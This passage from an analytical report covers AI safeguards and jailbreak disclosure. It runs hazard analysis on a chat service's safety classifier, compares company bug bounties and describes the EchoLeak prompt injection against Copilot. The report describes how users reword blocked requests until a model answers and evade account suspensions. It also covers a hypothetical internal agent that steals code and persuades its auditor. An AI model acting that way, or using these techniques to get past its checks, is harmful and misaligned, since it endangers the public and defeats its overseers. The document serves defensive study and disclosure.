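A fuller analysis would add the managers who set the team's budget, and perhaps a regulator, but even this short version shows a weakness in the design. The classifier receives only text, so its model of the situation contains nothing about who the user is, and it can't distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner who types the same words. In STAMP's terms, the jailbreak works like the false data in the friendly fire example, by making the controller's model of the situation wrong.

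### Four unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For each command, the analyst considers what happens if the controller withholds it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The classifier's command to block can be unsafe in all four ways.

| What goes wrong with the command | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
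|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The classifier does not block an answer that contains workable instructions for a poison | Dangerous instructions reach a user |
| Given when it should not be | The classifier blocks first-aid advice for a child who has swallowed a cleaning product | The service refuses a permitted request |
| Mistimed | The service displays each answer as the model writes it, and the classifier blocks only after the dangerous part is on the screen | Dangerous instructions reach a user |
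| Wrongly prolonged | The classifier keeps the conversation blocked after the user has moved on to a harmless question | The service refuses a permitted request |

Analysts do not yet ask why any of this would happen, or whether another safeguard would catch it. In the table, the wrongly blocked parent counts as much as the successful poisoner. A list of attacks would probably leave the parent out, because that case involves no attack.

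### One accident and one attack

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. This is the only step where STPA-Sec differs from STPA, because it also considers people who cause the unsafe action on purpose. Both scenarios below lead to the same unsafe control action, in which the classifier fails to block instructions for a poison.

**An accident.** A curious teenager asks in a language other than English what happens if you mix two cleaning products. The model's refusal training was mostly in English, so the model describes the reaction in detail. The classifier rates the exchange as harmless because the teenager's language hardly appeared in its training examples. The teenager tries the mixture and breathes in a toxic gas.

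A man who wants to poison a relative asks in English for instructions, and the model refuses. Over several evenings he tries other wordings, until one makes the request look like a harmless task. The model answers, and the classifier rates the exchange as harmless. He then posts the wording online, where other people start using it.

The two scenarios have the same constraint and the same owner. In both, the service gave a user workable instructions for serious harm, and the classifier missed them because its training had not prepared it for a request worded that way. Only the safeguards team can change that training, so that team owns the problem whatever the user intended.

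Some repairs also work for both. For example, the team could have the classifier judge the finished answer separately from the request, since instructions for making a toxic gas look much the same whatever the question was. This resembles Leveson's mechanical limiter, which would have stopped the centrifuges from spinning too fast whatever the software did. The classifier is weaker because it is another trained model, and an attacker can try to disguise the answer as well as the question.

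Testing for accidental failures has to differ from testing for deliberate attacks. Suppose the classifier misses one in 200 of the answers it should block. If ordinary users happen to prompt 1,000 such answers a month, about five get through. The team can measure the miss rate on a large set of labelled examples in each language, add training examples for the languages where the rate is highest, and measure again.

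The poisoner, however, can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 200 chance of success, his chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If account enforcement suspended him after five attempts, his chance would fall to about 2.5%, but he could bring it back to 63% by opening 40 accounts. The company's actual risk is higher, because he learns from each refusal, and a wording that has worked once may keep working for everyone who copies it. The team therefore needs skilled testers who try to break through, and needs to know how easily a suspended user can come back.

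Monitoring differs for a similar reason. Reviewers can catch the language problem by reading a random sample of conversations every month. But if the service handles ten million conversations a month and the reviewers read 10,000, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the one in which the poisoner succeeded. To find him, the team would have to search for patterns, such as a run of blocked requests followed by a success, or the same odd wording from unconnected accounts. It would also need a way for outsiders to report the wording he posted.

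The distressed user who rephrases a request until the model complies fits neither scenario neatly, but STPA-Sec lets the analyst write another scenario for the same unsafe control action. Account enforcement is harder because the company wants to suspend the poisoner, but suspending someone in crisis could cut them off from a service that might have directed them to help, and the company may not be able to tell the two apart from its logs. The analysis reveals this conflict while the company is still designing its rules, but the company has to resolve it.

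### What the method misses

Critics of STPA-Sec mainly complain that it gives analysts little help in thinking about attackers and tends to overlook confidentiality. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported limitations of this kind in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), after trying the method on a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. The four ways for a command to go wrong come from safety engineering and do not prompt an analyst to think about what an attacker would do.

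In response, they added guide words for deliberate causes, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and intentional congestion of a feedback path. These apply well to the chat service. The disguised request is a kind of tampered feedback. Users might manipulate the classifier by falsely complaining that it wrongly blocked answers, so that the team retrains it to be more lenient. Or they might flood the team with worthless reports to bury a genuine one. The guide words don't cover how skilled or persistent an attacker is likely to be, which the security levels in IEC 62443 at least grade.

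STPA-Sec neglects confidentiality because of the control structure itself. In Yu's example, a controller in a cooling system sends the command "increase the water flow". An analyst using STPA-Sec considers whether the command is right for the situation, but not whether someone could interfere with the channel that carries it. Anything that plays no part in controlling the process may not appear in the diagram.

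The chat service has this problem. To catch jailbreaks, the safeguards team keeps logs of conversations, many of them very private. The control structure above includes the logs only as information for the team and does not show where the company stores them, who else can open them or when it deletes them. A thief who copied the logs would expose users' private data without causing any of the classifier's four unsafe control actions.

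Yu's version of the method, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a data flow diagram. Analysts follow the data from one function to the next, using confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts for finding weaknesses. For the chat service, they would follow a message from the user's phone to the model, the classifier, the logs and the reviewer's screen, so their analysis would naturally include the stored logs.

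Yu compared the two methods on a smartphone app that locks and unlocks a car over Bluetooth. The data-flow version gave more detail about where in the data processing something could go wrong. STPA-Sec had one scenario in which someone maliciously modified the phone's software, while the data-flow version split this into three: a skipped encryption step that reported success, a forged key and an altered algorithm. STPA-Sec showed more clearly which service, such as registering a phone, an attack would affect.

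The comparison also weakens the complaint about confidentiality. Yu gave both analyses the same starting list of weaknesses, which included leaks of sensitive information. Using STPA-Sec, the researchers then found that a phone could register successfully while leaking the user's account name and password, and they traced the leak to eavesdropping or missing protection. Analysts who name data exposure as a loss at the start, as in the chat service, may therefore find much of what critics say the method overlooks. But this was a toy example, and the same researchers applied both methods to it.

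Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, tried a less drastic change on a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. They kept STPA-Sec and combined it with other threat-modelling techniques, one at a time. With a data-flow diagram, they found five more threats than with STPA-Sec alone, mostly missing encryption between components. They found two more by describing how someone might misuse the ship, and one each with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps, and a notation for business processes. They found none with a fifth technique, which models social interactions.

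Torkildson and colleagues also found more needs for encrypted communication when they did the security analysis before the safety analysis. But they had already analysed the same ship in an earlier study, so some of the gain may have come from knowing the ship better. The number of threats found also doesn't show whether the additional ones matter.

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) is aimed at systems such as power grids that join computers to physical equipment. Yu describes it as combining STPA and STPA-Sec in one framework, with explicit security constraints and a step that maps the abstract control structure onto real components. For the chat service, this step would map the box marked "classifier" to a program on particular servers. The analyst would then have to consider whether the service sends out unchecked answers or none at all when those servers are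 overloaded.

This analysis doesn't rank the scenarios, which Yu acknowledges is a limitation of STPA-based methods. A team with limited time needs some ranking. Suppose it could halve the classifier's misses by making it block more readily, but wrongly blocked answers would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. With ten million harmless answers a month, another 10,000 would be blocked. STPA-Sec links each error to the losses it can cause, but it has no way to weigh those losses against each other. Probabilities could help in some cases. Carlucci and colleagues note that the non-profit organisation SaferAI has estimated them for the steps of cyberattacks that use AI, where there are decades of data on how attackers behave. They consider this impossible for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, because it has never happened.

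### STPA applied to advanced AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The agent runs research experiments, can read and change the company's code, and can use a web browser. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The main loss is that the agent sends secret code out of the company. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work, and a team of developers can shut it down.

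Several scenarios in this analysis involve no broken parts. In one, the developers detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown to finish urgent research. In another, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. The first would carry over easily to the chat service, where the safeguards team might delay a classifier update because of a product launch. But Mylius does not analyse a jailbreak, since the adversary is the agent itself and the user is one of the company's own developers.

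Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He compared it with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was fairly easy. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

There is no direct evidence that STPA or STPA-Sec reduces incidents, from jailbreaks or anything else. Leveson, who developed the approach, counts about a hundred comparisons with older techniques and reports that it did better in all of them, but this typically meant finding more ways for a loss to happen. The closest evidence about incidents is a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system. They estimated that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.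 They made that estimate in hindsight, and it concerned the service's reliability rather than its resistance to attack. The pilot does suggest that a first analysis need not take much staff time.

Later work has extended the method to other AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used it to study how people might lose control of AI, beginning with a very simple control system. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the steps of STPA fit engineered components better than behaviour that a neural network has learned. The chat service raises the same issue, since its classifier has no written rule that an analyst could check for a mistake.

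*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the method's cost, which it presents as a bigger obstacle than doubts about its value. Language models can do part of the analysis, as Mylius also suggests, but a tool that overlooks a hazard is itself dangerous. The study therefore applies STPA to the analysis tool, treating the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers.

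None of these studies is about a jailbreak of a public chat service. The one by Carlucci and colleagues is probably the most relevant to jailbreaks, because it looks at who is responsible for what. They combined STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they reconstructed from legislation and the published policies of real companies. They warn that another analyst could draw a different control structure from the same documents. Likewise, another analyst of the chat service might have treated the model as the thing being controlled instead of as a controller.

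The documents described safeguards such as access controls and monitoring in some detail, but said much less about who was in charge of them. Carlucci and colleagues found four tasks that the documents assigned to nobody: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter, deciding to pause or restrict the system, and reporting incidents. The documents also named the controls that enforce the rules without saying who writes the rules. No controller had the authority to reduce the use of a model, although one could expand it. The companies may well have people doing all of these jobs without saying so publicly. The example of the invented chat service assigned the constraint to the safeguards team, but an outsider may have no way of finding out who owns it at a real company.

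## OpenAI's two bug bounties, and where a jailbreak report goes

Bug bounties partly reveal who handles jailbreaks at companies. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their published scopes list the flaws that qualify. To write a scope, a company has to decide which reports it wants and which team will read them. Some companies also publish their reasons.

OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its security bounty in 2023 and left them out again in 2026, when it opened a second bounty specifically for safety problems.

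### The 2023 exclusion

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty in April 2023. It was hosted by Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes for others, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported rewards from $200 to $20,000. According to TechTarget, the rules excluded issues with the content of the model's answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research, so it asked people to report them elsewhere.

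In a typical discrete bug, a chat service lets one user read another's conversations because a programmer forgot to check who was asking. An engineer adds the check, confirms that the exploit no longer works and closes the report. The film assistant that gives away an ending in a bedtime story is harder to fix. Its developer can train it to refuse bedtime stories about the plot, but another user might still get the ending by asking for a song.

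A bounty program also needs a rule for counting bugs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. This works badly for jailbreaks because it is unclear which ones share a cause. If they all result from imperfect refusal training, only the first jailbreak ever reported would earn a reward. But if every new wording counts as a separate flaw, the company might have to keep paying indefinitely.

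OpenAI's reasoning in 2023 resembles the mechanism test because it depended on what there was to fix, not on the intent of the person writing the prompt.

### What the Safety Bug Bounty covers

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that "pose meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from the safety and security bounties sort the reports and may move them between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership". A researcher who picks the wrong programme should therefore still reach the right team, if either programme accepts that kind of flaw.

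Much of the scope concerns agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites. The programme covers these problems:

- text from an outsider hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data
- an agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm
- a model reveals proprietary information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other company secrets
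- someone evades a suspension, gets around controls on automated use, or manipulates the signals that OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account.

None of the three tests would class all of these as safety failures. The hijack is a prompt injection, which involves an attacker and usually a data leak. A leak of company secrets harms OpenAI, so the harm test makes it a security failure. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide from another company that runs bounties, counts a leaked system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as a security issue. OpenAI's security bounty still covers flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions, and the safety list seems to consist mostly of abuses that did not fit there.

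A hijack must also work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so engineers need a flaw that recurs often enough for them to study it and check whether a repair has worked. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. If 10,000 people's agents read a planted text that works one time in 100, the attacker takes over about 100 agents, yet the flaw doesn't qualify.

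OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher should make, which matters for flaws near the threshold. In ten attempts, a hijack that works 40% of the time on average has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times. One that works 50% of the time on average has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

General jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could easily find with a search engine. A jailbreak that produces workable instructions for a poison is harder to dismiss, and might qualify under a separate clause. Under that clause, OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* quotes a related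 rule that also favours problems with a definite fix: OpenAI pays for bug fixes and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements".

The security bounty has a much higher maximum payout than the safety bounty. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a maximum of $7,500 for a safety report. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical security finding can now earn about 23 times as much. The gap does not necessarily mean OpenAI considers safety less important, since a critical security flaw could expose many users' data at once.

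### The private biology bounty

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, but in private. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited a vetted group of biology testers, and other applicants, to look for jailbreaks that would get dangerous biological information from its models. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

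OpenAI calls such a prompt a universal jailbreak, although it only has to work on five questions about one subject. This narrow definition makes successes easy to count, because OpenAI chooses the questions in advance and a prompt either gets all five answers or does not. Under the April terms, only the first complete success earned the full reward, though OpenAI may pay less for partial ones. The winning prompt may still exploit a weakness that has no discrete fix, but OpenAI was evidently willing to overlook that where the possible harm was severe and it could define success precisely.

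Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, it covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and had no end date.

### Where other companies send jailbreak reports

Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic also keep jailbreaks out of their ordinary security bounties. They differ in what they offer instead.

| Company | Where an outsider can send a jailbreak |
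|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty, for accepted applicants; otherwise a form for reporting content |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product |
| Meta | No dedicated route identified |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for model safety |
| Anthropic | Email addresses, a public form for biology, a private bounty and a separate programme for cyberattacks |

Google's (2023) bounty criteria excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online. This is a test of uplift, meaning what a model adds to a user's ability beyond other available tools. OpenAI's remark about search engines relies on the same idea. Google later created a separate AI bounty with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections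 and alignment issues. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope, while content violations went to other channels. The two accounts differ on prompt injection, but under both, a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text does not qualify.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google's reason, which is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk of abuse, which is often inherent in a useful feature. Google would often rather keep such a feature and limit its abuse at scale than switch it off.

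Deciding how much a chatbot should tell someone who may be a toxicologist or a poisoner takes chemists, policy staff and people who study how users behave. The engineers who handle ordinary bug reports can't settle it by editing a line of code, and retraining the model may also make it refuse more legitimate questions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They and Google could both be right, because a classifier might quickly learn to catch one family of disguised requests while the model remained vulnerable to others. But Google's argument is about repairs, and a company can acknowledge and track a report however long the repair takes. Tracking is, if anything, more important when repairs are slow.

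Meta limits its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, according to *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

In its contact file for researchers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) directs jailbreaks and prompt injections to a safety address, and other flaws to its security team or its bounty on HackerOne. OpenAI also handles prompt injection reports as safety reports. For security flaws, SpaceXAI offers up to $20,000 and asks for a severity rating on CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. It lists no reward or rating scale for model safety reports.

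Anthropic has the most routes for reporting jailbreaks, and they are the hardest to tell apart. Its security bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code, but the bounty policy gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments gives users a different address for them. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* is an open form for universal jailbreaks that yield information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since added a programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, with a draft scale for rating their severity.

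Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs an independent bounty called 0DIN that covers many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. 0DIN does not have to repair the models, which may be why it can accept jailbreaks that their developers reject.

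### An unanswered report

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research non-profit MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI did not answer the email, though it could have fixed the jailbreak without writing back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say whether the jailbreak later stopped working. Without a reply, someone in Barton-Cooper's position can't tell whether the danger has passed or whether to warn anyone else.

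The pair also tried Google's feedback tools. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. The form for legal complaints carried a notice that Google might take no action. Both tools collect reports about individual answers and have no place to explain the method that produced them, which a developer would need to know to block it.

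Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks might later help someone prove negligence. This gives companies a motive, but it is not evidence that SpaceXAI acted on it, since a company with too few people to answer reports would be just as silent.

They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has published a form for reporting jailbreaks involving biological weapons, and lists it in *Safeguards*, an index of its help pages. Anthropic also invited jailbreak reports by email in its security policy of May 2026. But it does not promise a reply or legal protection on the form's page, so the form only partly answers their complaint.

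### Secrecy and self-grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object more strongly to the terms that apply once a company accepts a researcher. Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without express consent, even after the company has resolved it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement makes clear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

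Anthropic's security policy is much more permissive. The company asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication, but supports their right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Whether Anthropic classes a flaw as safety or security can therefore affect who hears about it, and the weapons-related safety programme is the more secretive one. This reverses the usual expectation that the public should hear about a dangerous product quickly and about a security flaw only after a fix.

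Publishing a software flaw does users little harm once they have installed the update that fixes it. But instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt that produced them, and the prompt may still work on another company's model. These risks justify keeping the prompt and the answers secret, but they are a much weaker reason to hide the fact that someone found a jailbreak, or how long the company took to respond.

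Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. NDAs would continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

They also object that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and, ideally, appeals to an independent expert. For biological weapons, detailed criteria might reveal which steps are hardest or most important, so a developer would probably have to withhold some of the criteria from the public. An independent expert could still see all of them under an NDA.

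### Does exclusion remove legal protection?

Companies that run bounties often offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things the developer's usage policy forbids. If the safe harbour covers only flaws within a bounty's scope, excluding jailbreaks may leave the people who test for them unprotected.

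The slides for *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper whose 34 authors include lawyers and security specialists, list "No legal protections for third-party evaluators" among the obstacles to finding flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls on developers to adopt the protections that the first paper recommends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write more cautiously that safe harbours "may not clearly apply" to jailbreaks.

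The cautious version fits Anthropic's policy better, because excluding jailbreaks makes the protection from lawsuits uncertain without clearly removing it. Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. The policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email. A researcher who did so could argue that they had followed the policy exactly. Anthropic could answer that the policy concerns infrastructure and code, so a jailbreak is not the kind of vulnerability it covers. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith.

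OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as its security bounty, with some additions, so someone who reports an agent hijack is in a better position than someone who reports an ordinary jailbreak. xAI's contact file contains no promise to refrain from legal action, even for reports of security flaws. Under its terms, researchers take part at their own risk and can recover at most $200 from the company.

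Including jailbreaks in a bounty would not remove every legal risk, because a company's policy does not bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues discuss the most serious example, a model that generates sexual images of children. Possessing the evidence may be a crime, so a researcher who saves a screenshot for the report could break the law. They found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

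Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer suing someone over a jailbreak report. The uncertainty may still discourage cautious researchers from reporting, and nobody can count the reports they never send.

### Borrowing from software security

In 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far software security practices could help with "safeguard bypass". The term describes what happened without classifying it as a safety or security failure. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The article proposes principles for programmes that pay for bypasses and for programmes that only receive reports.

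Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* sets out the main principles. A developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. It should look for and address weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers. OpenAI's biology bounty defines its scope clearly with five questions, while reports made through Google's thumbs-down button are hard to track.

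The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, that a developer needs good basic security first, and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge a bypass without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle a bypass that works on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's disputes with the companies are mostly about these questions.

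In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that addresses flaws affecting several companies. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information, and only three let people report anonymously. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on several models had to fill in a different form for each developer.

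Someone using FLARE-AI does not have to decide whether a flaw belongs to safety or security. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve sexual material depicting children?

Answering yes to the third question stops the ordinary report and brings up advice on which authorities to contact. The answers to the other two determine the remaining questions and the suggested recipients. The second question asks what someone could do with the flaw, so unlike the intent test, it doesn't require the person reporting to know what anyone intended. A distressed user's successful rephrasing would probably also get a yes, because someone else could copy it for a worse purpose.

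The tool then produces one report in a standard format for whichever organisations the researcher selects. One is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In 2025 it published a note about a jailbreak affecting several chatbots. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC can review a report, contact the affected companies and issue a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

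Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse, an organisation with more authority than a reporting form. It would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them by a common standard. It would inform governments and every affected developer at once, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It would also pay rewards from a fund that developers contributed to, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them. Longpre's group had earlier wanted to test a similar body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, which Myers describes in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

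A clearinghouse would address both the conflict of interest in grading and the problem of warning several companies, but it would create new risks. Longpre and colleagues point out that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Deciding what counts as a reportable flaw means judging how AI should behave, and a single grader would impose its judgements on everyone. A clearinghouse that depended on the developers' money might also hesitate to publish embarrassing figures.

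The time limit is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. In software security, the wait normally ends when the vendor releases an update. With a jailbreak, the developer may block the reported wording in a week while close variants still work, and the clearinghouse would have to decide whether that counted as a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly avoid the problem by allowing only a general description of the method after the deadline.

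### The label or the cost of fixing

OpenAI's 2026 bounty covers safety problems, but it still excludes jailbreaks, except for flaws with a discrete fix. If OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks in 2023 only because they were a safety matter, the new programme should have accepted them. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks therefore explains their general exclusion better than the safety label does. Google gives much the same reason for excluding them, and 0DIN, which has no models to repair, pays for them.

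It may also explain why OpenAI accepts agent hijacks. The model's mistake is no easier to train away than a jailbreak, but as with the planted email, engineers can often limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions or making it ask the user before sending anything.

The biology bounty fits this explanation less well. A jailbreak about biology is no easier to fix than one about burglary, yet OpenAI offers $50,000 for it. The possible harm seems severe enough to outweigh the difficulty of the fix. Trivial jailbreaks are also so easy to produce that paying for all of them would bring in more reports than staff could read, so a company has reason to limit its bounty to severe ones even if it could fix the rest.

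The label matters more after a report has arrived. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's security form had arrangements for coordination with other organisations and public disclosure, while its form for reporting content had neither. A bounty's scope shows only whose reports a company wants. OpenAI, Google and the others may have large teams working on jailbreaks they find themselves, and those teams may be responsible for the problem without having a public contact address.

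Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks is open to anyone, requires no NDA and allows publication once the researcher and the company have agreed on the timing, but it pays nothing. Its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks pays and is closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer another explanation for the difference, attributing the cyber programme's openness to outside pressure because Anthropic set it up after the US government intervened over a reported jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model. The subject of each programme may also have played a part, since companies can repair the software flaws that a cyber jailbreak reveals, but nobody can withdraw a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

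## Two public advisories: a jailbreak affecting many chatbots and a data leak in Microsoft Copilot

A report to a bounty programme usually stays between the researcher and the company. Software security also has public channels, which give a flaw a shared name so that everyone who uses the product can find out about it. In 2025, researchers reported two chatbot jailbreaks through these channels, and other researchers reported a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The leak received a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but the public note on the jailbreaks contains neither.

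### Two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) on April 25, 2025. It credited David Kuzsmar with reporting one jailbreak and Jacob Liddle with the other. The first worked on eight assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on each assistant, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems.

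CERT/CC warned that someone could use the jailbreaks to get instructions about illegal drugs or weapons, or to produce phishing emails and malware. It also warned that an attacker could hide behind a legitimate chatbot service. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but said the risk was higher because they worked on so many chatbots.

CERT/CC did not explain the low rating. One possible reason is that a jailbreak only produces text, and somebody has to act on it before anyone is hurt. That is more reassuring for a phishing email, which most criminals could write themselves, than for weapons instructions, which may be what the person lacks.

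CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, then responsible for Grok, on April 8, 17 days before publication. Of these companies, only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. DeepSeek concluded that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the example it received were hallucinations and that no real information had leaked. It therefore classed the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak but also names it among the services on which that jailbreak worked.

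The other six companies have the status "Unknown", and Microsoft is missing from the list of vendors even though Copilot is among the affected products. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it did not name them, so readers could not tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

### A leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Copilot flaw, which its finders named EchoLeak, is a real version of the planted email that makes an office assistant leak data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send confidential information to the outsider.

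The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how his team at the company Aim Security found the flaw. The attack combined prompt injection with ordinary software weaknesses and could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the employee's earlier chats. As far as the team knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented it.

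The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, so customers had nothing to install. The public CVE entry followed on June 11, after the fix, as is usual in coordinated disclosure.

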